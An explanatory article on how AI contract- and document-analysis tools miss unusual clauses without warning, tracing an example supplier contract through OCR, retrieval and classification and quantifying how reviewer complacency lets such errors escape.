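# AI document-analysis failures on unusual inputs and complacency in human review

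## How AI tools read documents and where people check them

AI document-analysis tools sort documents by type, pull facts out of them, summarise them, or flag passages that may cause trouble. Lawyers use them on contracts, accountants on invoices and receipts, and many other offices on forms. The tools save a great deal of reading but make mistakes, so organisations usually ask a person to check some or all of the output.

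An AI tool works best on documents like those its makers used to build and test it, and it can fail on an unusual one without any visible sign. The person checking its output tends to look less closely when the tool has usually been right. An unusual document is therefore likely to reach a reviewer who has little reason to expect a problem.

### One contract, from scan to screen

Suppose a company is buying a competitor, and its lawyers need to know what the competitor's several hundred supplier contracts commit it to. One contract is a forty-page scanned agreement with a software supplier. Clause 14 contains an ordinary cap, limiting the supplier's liability to the fees paid in the previous twelve months. It doesn't mention an exception that appears in an unusual place. The definition of "Confidential Information" on page 3 ends by saying that no limit on liability in the agreement applies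 to losses from disclosing that information. If the supplier leaks customer data, the competitor can therefore claim the whole loss.

The tool starts with an image of each page. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the image into characters, and layout analysis identifies which characters form a paragraph, a table or a heading. *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven et al., 2026) describes LEXI, a system that the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS built with a law firm for this kind of review. LEXI records the page and position of every paragraph so that it can later show a lawyer where an answer came from.

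Mistakes at this stage carry forward. Anvari (2026), in *From Pixels to Pairs*, lists swapped characters, broken words, damaged numbers and lines in the wrong order, and adds that flattening a form into plain text removes the spacing that ties a label to its value. Answers can be wrong even when the overall recognition score is good. In *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026), one of eleven page types had 82.9% recognition accuracy but only 53.0% correct answers. The same question-answering setup got everything right when it had perfect text. Some tools skip OCR and give the model the page image, which isn't necessarily better. In *OCR or Not?* (2026), an older model, Pixtral Large, averaged 73.3 points on recognised text, 63.1 on images alone and 70.4 on both together.

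The next step is to classify the document. LEXI picks from 72 types, and the confirmed type determines which list of questions the system uses to analyze the document. A wrong label can therefore leave out relevant questions. If the supplier agreement were confirmed as a confidentiality agreement, the tool might never check for a liability cap.

Tools also have to break up long documents. LEXI divides them into overlapping chunks of several pages, sends each chunk to a language model, and then uses another model call to reconcile the answers. Other tools use retrieval, which means they search the document for the passages that look most relevant to a question and show the model only those. The quality of the search greatly affects the results. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models*, Han and Jalagam (2025) tested a pipeline at the file-storage company Box using F1, a score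 from 0 to 1 that drops both when a tool misses facts and when it reports false ones. With the same model and the same limit on text, the pipeline scored 0.66 with ordinary similarity search and 0.94 with passages chosen with the help of the known right answers.

For the supplier contract, a search for "limitation of liability" will easily find clause 14, but it may well miss the definition of Confidential Information, which is mostly about something else. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, measured a closely related problem on CUAD, a public collection of 510 commercial contracts with expert labels. The definition that a question depended on appeared in only 29% to 44% of the retrieved sets of passages. One of the contracts requires a distributor to report misuse of the "Trademarks", which the contract elsewhere limits to a list in an exhibit. A model given only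 the reporting clause answered wrongly about a name outside the list, but answered correctly when it also had the definition. Chunking causes a milder version of this problem, since the model call that reads clause 14 may not include page 3. The exception is then picked up only if the call that reads page 3 treats a sentence about confidentiality as an answer to a question about liability.

For each question, LEXI then returns an answer, an explanation and a word-for-word snippet with its page number. It also marks the answer as exact (copied from the document), inferred, or not found. Ordinary software searches the document for the snippet and highlights it on the page only if it finds it. Some tools also add flags. The system in *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025), for instance, classifies clauses as acceptable or problematic and proposes new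 wording for the problematic ones.

The lawyer then sees a screen with the answer on one side and the highlighted page on the other. She can accept or correct the answer, add a comment and mark the item complete. For the supplier contract, the tool reports a standard cap of twelve months' fees, highlights clause 14 and shows no warning.

### Trained classifiers and general language models

Older and newer tools produce the results on that screen in different ways. The earliest relied on templates and hand-written text patterns, which Han and Jalagam call brittle when documents vary. Later tools used models that engineers trained on thousands of clauses, each labelled by a person as a liability cap, a renewal term and so on. These models can assign only the labels they were trained on, so adding a new one means collecting examples and training again.

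Most current tools use a general language model instead. A lawyer describes what to look for, and the model answers without labelled examples. LEXI works this way, which lets a legal team redefine its document types for each deal. However, it is harder to say which documents such a tool is suited to. Someone can inspect a trained classifier's training set, but a general model's training data is vast and mostly unpublished, so a user can rarely tell whether it contained anything like the contract under review.

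### Wrong findings and missing findings

A wrong finding is a false statement in the tool's output. If the tool had reported a cap of six months' fees, the lawyer could have corrected it in seconds by following the output's link to clause 14 and reading "twelve".

A missing finding is an error in which the tool's output leaves out something that matters, as with the exception on page 3. Clicking through to clause 14 doesn't reveal the omission, because the clause does contain a cap of twelve months' fees, and if anything the accurate highlight makes the answer look more reliable. The lawyer doesn't know where the gap is, so to find the exception she has to read more or less the whole contract. Williams (2026) similarly argues in *From Process to Evidence* that a reviewer of AI-drafted legal filings can check a fabricated citation against the record but can find a missing authority only by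 redoing the work.

The two can be hard to tell apart. A summary that called the contract's cap "standard, with no exceptions" would be false, and so would count as a wrong finding. But it would come from the same gap, and a reviewer who checked the cited clause would still pass it. In practice, it matters more whether the evidence against an answer is in the place where the tool sends the reviewer.

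Asking directly about exceptions helps somewhat. The clause categories in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) include both "Cap On Liability" and "Uncapped Liability", and the second covers contracts that lift the cap for just one type of breach. A tool that asks both questions has two chances to find the language on page 3. If it still fails, the screen at least shows a line reporting that no such clause exists, but that line has no passage to click on and looks like every other negative result. In *ContractEval*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models whole CUAD contracts with one question per clause type and told them to reply "no related clause" if they found nothing. That was the right reply for about 70% of the questions, so a reviewer working through such a list would see mostly correct negatives, with the false ones mixed in.

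Missing and wrong findings that come with no visible sign of failure are silent errors. The supplier contract produced one.

### Recall, precision and unfamiliar documents

Two measures correspond roughly to the two kinds of error. Recall is the share of the items that a tool should find that it does find:

recall = items correctly found ÷ items that exist

Precision is the share of the items flagged by the tool that it was right to flag:

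precision = items correctly found ÷ items flagged

Suppose 20 of the competitor's contracts contain an exception to the liability cap, and the tool flags 18 contracts, 15 of them correctly. Recall is 15/20, or 75%, and precision is 15/18, or 83%. F1, the score used in the Box tests, is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.79. A reviewer can calculate precision by checking the 18 flagged contracts, but recall also depends on the five exceptions the tool missed. Somebody has to read contracts it didn't flag to find them, so the missing-finding problem also applies to a whole collection.

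A tool can also improve on one measure by doing worse on another. In the ContractEval results, the small model Gemma 3 4B never gave a false "no related clause", yet its F1 was only 0.188, presumably because it almost always returned some text.

Such scores apply only to the documents in the test. An out-of-distribution input differs systematically from the data a tool's makers used to train or test it. The whole document may be unfamiliar, such as a handwritten lease given to a tool built on typed ones, or only one sentence may be unusual, as with the supplier contract. Han and Jalagam's figures suggest how much scores can vary between sets of documents. Their best setup for one model scored 0.82 on CUAD, which they had also used to train the passage selector, and 0.43 on Box's own lease contracts. Unfamiliarity probably explains only part of the gap, since the lease task required more than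 40 facts per contract and the CUAD task required eight.

Small tests leave even more room for undetected errors. A human expert compared 41 of LEXI's extracted answers with reference answers, and all 41 matched. Hübers and colleagues say this is too few for a robust estimate. A tool that is wrong 7% of the time would still get all 41 right about once in twenty tries. The test also provides almost no information about how LEXI handles wording that appears in one contract in 500.

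### Names for the reviewer's mistakes

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have two terms for what can go wrong on the other side of the screen.

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its risk of error warrants. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* breaks the usual definitions into three parts: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some proper standard requires, and performs worse as a result. Checking less often is complacent only when it falls short of that standard. A lawyer may be using her time well if she skims a tool's output on trivial facts, which it almost never gets wrong, but she is complacent if she skims liability terms just as quickly, because one miss there could cost millions.

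Automation bias means giving a machine's output too much weight against other evidence. An older definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, describes people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The lawyer shows automation bias if she remembers an email in which the supplier agreed to unlimited liability for data leaks, but sees the tool's standard cap and decides that she must have misremembered. If she never thought to look beyond clause 14 because the last three hundred caps were fine, complacency is the better word. The two are hard to separate, and the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats them as overlapping results of how people direct their attention. It found both problems in experts as well as novices.

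*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* links complacency to unfamiliar inputs in medical AI. It describes a usually reliable system that is given a case unlike its training data and predicts a low risk of cancer with high confidence. A busy clinician then doesn't question the prediction.

The words "omission" and "commission" can refer to the person's mistakes or the AI's, depending on the field. In much human-factors research, they refer to the person's. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* counts an omission error when someone misses a prescribing problem because the software raised no alert, and a commission error when someone acts on a false alert. Williams uses the words for mistakes in the AI's output, where an omission is something missing and a commission is something false. If the tool misses the page 3 exception and the lawyer doesn't notice, "omission" would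 describe the tool's failure in Williams's usage but the lawyer's in human-factors research. The terms "missing finding" and "wrong finding" avoid this ambiguity because they refer only to the tool.

### Who checks what

In the most cautious common arrangement, a person checks every answer the tool gives. LEXI's designers chose this for extracted facts, and no answer enters the final report until a lawyer has reviewed it. But checking every answer doesn't require reading every page, so a lawyer can conscientiously confirm each answer about the supplier contract and never open page 3. Rereading the full contract would catch the exception, but it would take up most of the time the tool was supposed to save.

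Many organisations instead have people check only flagged items. In *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, experts make the final decisions on edge cases and high-stakes clauses. When labelling document types, LEXI can apply a single clear label directly, but it shows a lawyer ranked alternatives when several labels seem plausible. This catches errors only if they fall among the flagged items, and some don't. In one of LEXI's two test collections, the strongest model returned barely more than one label per document on average, and its list omitted the correct main label for about three of the 73 documents. LEXI could have treated some of those as clear cases and applied the wrong label without review. Flags based on a model's uncertainty seem even less reliable for redefined words. In Wu and Xiao's synthetic questions about such words, one model's stated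 confidence and the disagreement among its repeated answers were both little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The remaining option is for reviewers to check a random sample, say 100 of 2,000 contracts, by comparing the tool's output with the documents. This can give a fair estimate of how often the tool errs overall, including on items it never flagged, but reviewers correct the output only for the contracts in the sample. Sampling also often misses rare problems. If four of the 2,000 contracts contain an exception like the one on page 3, a random sample of 100 will include none of them about 81% of the time. Reviewers would also need to read the sampled contracts in full. If they only compared each answer with its highlighted passage, they would mark the tool's answer for the supplier contract as correct.

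## Why tools trained on common documents fail on unusual ones

Developers usually train AI models to do well on average, and rare kinds of documents barely affect the average, which explains some failures on unusual documents. In other cases, the model has learned a cue that works only on familiar documents, or the law that applies to the wording has changed since training. General language models are trained on far more kinds of text, and their failures often start in another part of the tool, such as a search that misses the relevant page.

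### Training for the average

During training, software measures how wrong the model is on each example. This number is the loss (ℓ), and the software adjusts the model to reduce its average over all n examples:

average loss = (1/n) × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ)

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, treat the training data as a mixture of groups. If each group makes up a share p of the examples and has an average loss L, the same quantity is

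average loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₘLₘ

Suppose exceptions hidden in definitions, like the one on page 3 of the supplier contract, make up 0.1% of the training clauses. With the usual loss function, raising the probability the model gives the right label on these clauses from 5% to 90% cuts their loss from 3.0 to 0.1. Yet this lowers the average loss over all clauses by only 0.0029. Cutting the loss on all the other clauses from 0.100 to 0.097 would lower the average by about as much.

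Overall test scores can hide a tool's failures on unusual clauses. If one clause in 1,000 is unusual, a tool that gets 98% of ordinary clauses right and every unusual one wrong scores 97.9%. If it handled the unusual clauses as well as the ordinary ones, it would score 98.0%. On a test of 10,000 clauses, that difference is smaller than the sampling error.

Sagawa and colleagues measured much larger gaps in practice. One model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most of the waterbirds in its training photographs appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 photographs showed a waterbird on land. The model was right 97.3% of the time on average but only 60.0% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background. The corresponding figures were 94.8% and 41.1% for identifying hair colour in celebrity photographs, and 82.5% and 65.7% for judging whether one sentence contradicts another.

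However, the models labelled at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in the worst group, then failed on new examples of the same kind. The average-loss argument is therefore incomplete, because a model can fit rare cases without learning anything from them that applies to new ones. Training on the worst group's loss and preventing the model from fitting its training data perfectly together raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6% for birds and 86.7% for hair colour. This method requires someone to define the groups first, and a developer who has never thought about exceptions inside definitions won't create a group for them.

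### Three kinds of shift

Most models rely on the assumption that the data they process in use will come from the same distribution as their training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-world assumption. Documents can break it in several ways.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the right answer for any given input, P(y|x), doesn't. This can happen to document classifiers, which researchers mostly test on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Nearly all the pages are scans of paper, and none is newer than 2006. For *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers*, Larson, Lim and colleagues (2022) collected invoices, letters and résumés from other industries, many of them recent and created on a computer. A modern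 invoice looks different from a tobacco company's invoice from 1975, but "invoice" is still the right label.

Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that the model has no label for. Larson and colleagues also collected sheet music, court documents and schedules, which are out-of-scope because they fit none of RVL-CDIP's 16 categories. A classifier that must choose one of the 16 labels will mislabel all of them, however well it tells the 16 apart.

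Under concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes, so P(y|x) is different. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) describe a German tenant who objects to the termination of a lease by email. Before January 1, 2025, the objection was invalid because the law required a signed letter. An email is now enough. A tool that learned the old rule would misjudge the email even though its wording is ordinary.

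(Terminology varies here. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for a change in the relationship between inputs and answers, which is closer to concept shift.)

Prior and colleagues tested two models on 115 questions about German laws that had changed after the models' training. Without access to the new text, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40%, worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Its reasoning was never fully correct, and it never declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times and got 24% right. When the researchers supplied provisions filtered by date, both models got at least 83% right. So this kind of failure is largely fixable if the tool's makers know the law has changed and keep dated versions of it.

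Changed wording alone may do less harm than a changed rule. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) gave 13 models Thai court cases with either the law in force at the time or the current version. The wrong version lowered scores by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale for 428 items where an amendment had changed the rule, but did not lower them for 331 items where it had changed only the wording. This is somewhat reassuring about unusual phrasing, though a legislature's redrafting is probably much less unusual than the wording of an eccentric contract.

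Real events can combine all of these shifts. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine brought new offences, altered procedural deadlines and a surge of military cases to Ukrainian courts. In *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026), accuracy fell by 27.9 percentage points when a model trained on pre-war cases was tested on wartime ones. The best and worst general models differed by at most 12.1 points on any single task, so the period of the training data mattered more than the choice of model. Accuracy fell less when a model was trained on wartime cases and tested on older ones, apparently because wartime courts still apply most of the older law.

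### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to that answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) argues that many seemingly separate failures of AI models come from shortcuts.

In one simple demonstration, researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers put the shapes in other positions, its accuracy dropped to chance, because it had learned to use position where a person would have used shape.

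Nothing in the training data favoured shape over position, since both rules gave the right answer every time. The usual test couldn't distinguish the two rules either. Developers typically shuffle their data, train on most of it and test on the rest, so any shortcut that works on the training portion also works on the test portion. Only a test on systematically different data can reveal the problem. Many legal benchmarks split their cases at random in this way. *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) points out that three leading ones do, which hides how quickly a model goes out of date.

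The same thing could easily happen with contracts. Suppose every liability cap and every exception in a training set appears under the heading "Limitation of Liability". A classifier could learn to rely on the heading and still score very well on held-out contracts from the same set. It would then miss the exception on page 3, under "Definitions". Real document collections contain stranger cues, such as the litigation numbers stamped on RVL-CDIP's pages.

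Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. Geirhos and colleagues note that large datasets still contain systematic biases, and that the most common loss function encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple feature that works. They also describe how the language model BERT could beat chance at picking the right line of argument just by detecting the word "not".

A shortcut is particularly dangerous if it fails on the cases that matter most. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC, roughly the chance that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, was 0.87. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. A drain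 is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did worst on untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis. About 80% of the positive test cases had drains, so the overall score mostly reflected them.

### Why confidence can be high on an unfamiliar document

Many classifiers attach a confidence figure to each label. The model first gives each of its K labels a raw score z, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

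confidence in label i = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

Consider a classifier with only three labels, and suppose it gives these scores to an ordinary invoice and to a page of sheet music:

| | Invoice | Letter | Résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the ordinary invoice | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Score for the sheet music | 1 | −4 | −5 |
| Confidence, for either page | 99.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The sheet music gets a much lower score on every label, as one would hope. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and those are the same for both pages, so the classifier labels the sheet music an invoice with 99.1% confidence. That figure measures how far "invoice" is ahead of the other labels, not how much the page resembles an invoice, and the formula can't return "none of these".

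Confidence can rise as inputs become less like the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for a common class of neural networks. Far enough from the training data, the network's score for each label changes at a constant rate, so the gaps between scores keep growing. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the top label 67% confidence, but scores of 10, 5 and 0 give it 99%. In almost every direction away from the data, confidence approaches 100%. The proof doesn't directly apply to scanned pages, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values have a fixed range.

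In practice, softmax confidence is more useful than these arguments suggest. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) report that it typically scores between 75% and 99% at separating familiar from unfamiliar images, where guessing would score 50%. They argue that a trained network responds mainly to the features that distinguish its own classes. An unfamiliar image usually has few of these features, or has them in odd combinations, so no label scores much higher than the others. Confidence fails mostly when an unfamiliar image produces the same internal features as a familiar one. Pretraining on broader data reduces this overlap.

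The supplier contract is still harder to detect as unusual than the images in those tests. The images came from entirely different collections, whereas the contract differs from ordinary ones in only one sentence. The tool also read clause 14 correctly and had good reason to be confident about it, but its confidence score doesn't reflect the sentence on page 3, which it never connected to the question. Abstention rules that pass low-confidence answers to a person would therefore probably let this answer through.

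### What changes with general language models

A general language model is trained on so much data that it has probably seen many leases, invoices and liability exceptions, which leaves fewer documents unfamiliar to it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that pretraining does widen a model's coverage, but can also make the model look robust because the benchmark resembles the pretraining data. The model may then fail when the goal or the hidden assumptions change. The average-loss problem also occurs in later training, where frequent or easy prompts can dominate the average, as *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes.

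Language models are also biased towards common wording. They learn by predicting the next word, and *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that this would make them less accurate when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant. It predicted a smaller effect when the input is improbable. In one test, described in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found the same tendency in OpenAI's o1, although o1 did better overall. Both models are old now, and the effect may well be much smaller in current ones.

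In a contract, the pull could turn a cap of "eleven months' fees" into the far more common twelve. Standard terms are especially familiar to language models. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) lists companies' terms and conditions among the texts that models memorise, because they appear word for word on many websites. But in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), the training documents with the rarest words were typically the most memorised. As with the bird photographs, though, storing one rare example doesn't mean a model can handle the next. LEXI's search for each quoted snippet would catch a misquoted "twelve", but a tool that only paraphrases has no such protection.

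Other failures happen before the model reads anything. Some tools cut off long documents, and one reviewed US veterans' contracts using only their opening text. Text recognition is another weak point. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) kept the classifier's design the same and changed only the recognition software, and accuracy shifted by 4.1 to 8.3 percentage points. Successive generations of LayoutLM, a well-known family of document models, had differed by less than one point.

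Unusual layouts can also cause a page reader to skip text. El Hachem, Nassar and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Layout Priors for Robust Out-of-Distribution Visual Document Understanding*, tested a small model that converts page images into structured text. On 10,000 pages whose structures were absent from its training data, it had an F1 score of only 0.37. The researchers traced such failures to the model having to locate each region of the page before reading it. When it got the location wrong, it left out text or repeated itself. They then retrained it to use a map of the page from a separate detector, and its score rose to 0.92.

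Clauses that interact across distant pages are also difficult. The closest evidence concerns statutes. One of Prior and colleagues' questions involves an auditor who negligently approved false accounts in March 2020, costing the client €1.2 million. The answer depends on both the provisions on the auditor's duties and a separate one that capped liability at €1 million at the time. With date-filtered provisions chosen from a table of contents, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome on 81% of questions about one provision and 79% of those about several. Its reasoning was fully correct less often, on 49% of the single-provision questions and 37% of the others. Combining provisions seems to be a moderate problem once the model has them all, so finding the relevant clauses is probably the weaker step for the supplier contract.

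Finally, the tool's list of questions may not cover the unusual term, and then even a perfect model can leave it out. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe the same problem in medical imaging, where developers train and test models on incomplete lists of labels. Specialists can extend the list, but only with categories they think of, and new treatments or diseases can make it out of date. A contract tool's questions can also go out of date because drafters keep inventing terms.

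### Telling unfamiliar from hard or badly specified

All these failures look the same to the lawyer using the tool, which reports a standard cap and gives no warning. Only some are out-of-distribution failures, and the remedies differ. Someone who already knows about the exception can often find the cause by changing one thing at a time and rerunning the tool.

| Change | Likely cause if the tool now finds the exception |
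|---|---|
| Replace page 3 with a corrected transcript | Text recognition |
| Give the model page 3 and clause 14 together | Retrieval or chunking |
| Ask whether anything in the agreement lifts the cap | The question list |
| Put the exception in standard wording, in the same place | Unfamiliar wording |
| Move the exception to clause 14, with the same wording | Unfamiliar position, or trouble linking distant passages |

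Failures caused by unfamiliar wording or position are the most likely to be out-of-distribution failures. A poor question list is a specification error. A retrieval failure can be either, because the search may work well on common contracts and fail on this one, or it may return too few passages for any long contract.

If none of the changes works, the clause may just be hard. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) distinguishes groups that a model handles poorly because they are rare from groups that are inherently difficult because they closely resemble another class. Giving rare groups more weight in training can help with rarity, but it doesn't remove inherent difficulty. An exception drafted so badly that two experienced lawyers disagree about it would be hard even if the training data contained thousands like it. Rare cases are often also difficult, however. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found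 that a model caught 98.1% of hip fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up only 6% of the cases.

### When nobody outside the developer knows the training data

A serious objection to using "out-of-distribution" for general language models is that if their training data are unknown, nobody can say which documents differ from them. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) raises the question of how to define a shift when pretraining may already have included parts of the test data. A strange-looking lease from a public website might appear many times in a model's training data, while a plain one from a private archive might not appear at all.

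Researchers can work around this in a few ways, but each limits what they can study. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on machine-written children's stories that should contain no typos, then added typos in controlled amounts. El Hachem and colleagues knew what their small page reader had trained on. Prior and colleagues used laws that changed after the models' training ended, which works for large commercial models but only for material with a clear date. None of these methods can show whether the exception in the supplier contract was unfamiliar to a commercial model.

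When a general model misreads an unusual clause, the explanation that the clause was missing from its training data is usually a guess. But a company deciding how far to rely on a tool mostly needs to know whether its own documents resemble those used to measure the tool's accuracy. It can find that out without knowing what was in the model's pretraining data.

Any comparison between how a language model was tested and how it will be used has to cover more than the documents. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines the evaluation distribution to include the prompts, the answer format and the scoring rule. A vendor might count an answer as correct if it finds the cap in a contract, while the buyer's lawyers also need every exception to that cap. The tool would then face a distribution shift even on the same contracts.

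Geirhos and colleagues mention that a practical way to check whether two collections differ is to train a simple classifier to tell them apart. If it can reliably separate a company's contracts from the vendor's test contracts, the collections differ in some systematic way, though not necessarily one that affects accuracy. Because the check compares whole collections, it would almost certainly miss one odd sentence in one agreement. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) treats shift in images as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. Contracts also vary by degree, from a renamed heading to an exception in an unexpected definition.

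## How much protection a human check adds when errors are rare

An error reaches the final report only if the tool makes it and the reviewer then misses it. The share of the tool's errors that she detects is her catch rate, and those she misses are escaped errors. Suppose the inputs fall into groups, each with its own share of the total (p), tool error rate (e) and catch rate (c). Then

escaped errors per input = sum over all groups of p × e × (1 − c)

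Suppose a tool analyzes 10,000 clauses, of which 200 are unusual. It errs on 0.5% of the ordinary clauses and 30% of the unusual ones, which makes 49 + 60 = 109 errors. Its overall accuracy is 98.9%, but more than half of its errors are in the 2% of clauses that are unusual. With the tool's accuracy unchanged, about 22 errors remain if the reviewer catches 80% of them, and about 76 remain if she catches 30%.

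When people check only flagged items, they catch no errors in the rest. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates such a system for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. The AI flags 80% of the payment errors it can detect, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so 64% of the detectable errors are fixed. Lowering either rate to 60% would reduce that to 48%. With the lower flagging rate, 17 jurisdictions reach the target with AI-only review and 25 with a combination of AI and ordinary case review. Under the combination, failed corrections do more harm than missed flags because an unflagged case can still come up for ordinary review, while a flagged case is not reviewed again.

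### Clauses that are hard for both

The reviewer is probably worse at catching errors in unusual clauses than in ordinary ones. If she catches 80% of errors in ordinary clauses and 30% in unusual ones, she misses about 10 ordinary errors and 42 unusual ones, or 52 in all.

Someone who knew only the averages would expect far fewer. The tool errs on 1.09% of clauses, and the catch rate averaged over all clauses is 79%, so multiplying the averages gives 23 escaped errors. The missing term is a covariance:

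average of e × (1 − c) = (average e) × (average of 1 − c) + covariance of e and (1 − c)

The covariance is positive when the clauses that are difficult for the tool are also difficult for the reviewer. In this example, it accounts for 29 of the 52 escaped errors. A company could easily overestimate its reviewers' catch rate if it tested them by planting known errors in randomly chosen clauses. Nearly all of those clauses would be ordinary, so the company would measure a catch rate of about 79%, while the rate for errors the tool actually makes is 52%.

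The exception on page 3 of the supplier contract is plausibly hard for both the tool and the reviewer, since a lawyer looking for liability terms may skim the definitions for the same reason that the tool's search passes over them. But the covariance can also be negative. A smudged figure that text recognition misreads may be obvious to a person, and a human check adds more protection against such errors than the averages suggest.

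### How a better tool can let more errors through

Suppose an update cuts a tool's error rate from 5% to 2%, and the reviewer, seeing fewer mistakes, relaxes and catches only 40% of errors instead of 80%. These figures are again illustrative. The share of answers with an uncaught error rises from 5% × 20% = 1.0% to 2% × 60% = 1.2%.

Writing 1 for the old arrangement and 2 for the new one, the result gets worse when e₂(1 − c₂) is greater than e₁(1 − c₁), or

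(1 − c₂) ÷ (1 − c₁) > e₁ ÷ e₂

More errors get past review only if the share that the reviewer misses grows by a larger factor than the tool's error rate shrinks. Here the tool's error rate falls by a factor of 2.5, but the share she misses triples. The break-even catch rate, at which as many errors get through as before, is 50%.

At worst, a reviewer misses every error the new tool makes, so the rate of escaped errors can't exceed the tool's error rate. Once that rate is below 1.0%, the old rate of escaped errors, fewer errors escape than before even if nobody checks. A moderate improvement in the tool is therefore riskier in this respect than a very large one.

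However, that limit applies separately to each kind of clause. In the 10,000-clause example, suppose an update cuts the tool's error rate on ordinary clauses from 0.5% to 0.1% but doesn't change it on unusual ones. Overall accuracy rises to 99.3%. If the reviewer's catch rate then falls to 40% on ordinary clauses and 10% on unusual ones, about 60 errors escape, up from 52. Because the tool is no better at unusual clauses than before, any drop in the reviewer's catch rate on them lets more errors through.

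Reviewers can lose skill as well as attention. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models an organisation that decides how much to invest in people's ability to check. If a better automated checker reduces the benefit of further improvements in human ability, the organisation's best choice is to train people less, and they then detect fewer errors if the checker is disrupted.

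### How much evidence a reviewer needs

Signal detection theory treats a reviewer's ability to tell errors from correct answers separately from her readiness to challenge an answer. It assumes that answers vary in how suspicious they look to her. Errors look more suspicious on average, but some correct answers look more suspicious than some errors. Her sensitivity, d′, is the difference between the average suspicion for errors and for correct answers, in standard deviations. Her criterion is the level of suspicion at which she challenges an answer.

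Sensitivity can be estimated from her catch rate and her false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct answers she challenges:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(catch rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. The second term matters because a reviewer who challenged every answer would catch every error even if they couldn't tell errors from correct answers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that counting only caught errors in a test rewards suspicion, and recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors.

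The best criterion depends on how common errors are. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) calculates it from the probability of a signal, the sensitivity and the costs of the possible outcomes. For a reviewer who wants to minimise the total cost of her mistakes, the standard rule is to challenge an answer when the evidence is more than this many times likelier to come from an error than from a correct answer:

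((1 − e) ÷ e) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, this threshold is 1 when the tool errs 5% of the time and about 10 when it errs 0.5% of the time. The following illustrative figures are for an ideal reviewer with a d′ of 1.68:

| Tool error rate | Catch rate | Correct answers challenged | Escaped errors, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
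| 20% | 96% | 53% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 61% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 0.5% | 29% | 1% | 0.4% |

Her ability and attention are the same in every row. Her catch rate falls because, when errors are rare, a suspicious-looking answer is usually correct. Escaped errors rise slightly between the first and second rows, although her total costs fall because she raises far fewer false alarms. Experiments on the prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, test whether real reviewers behave similarly.

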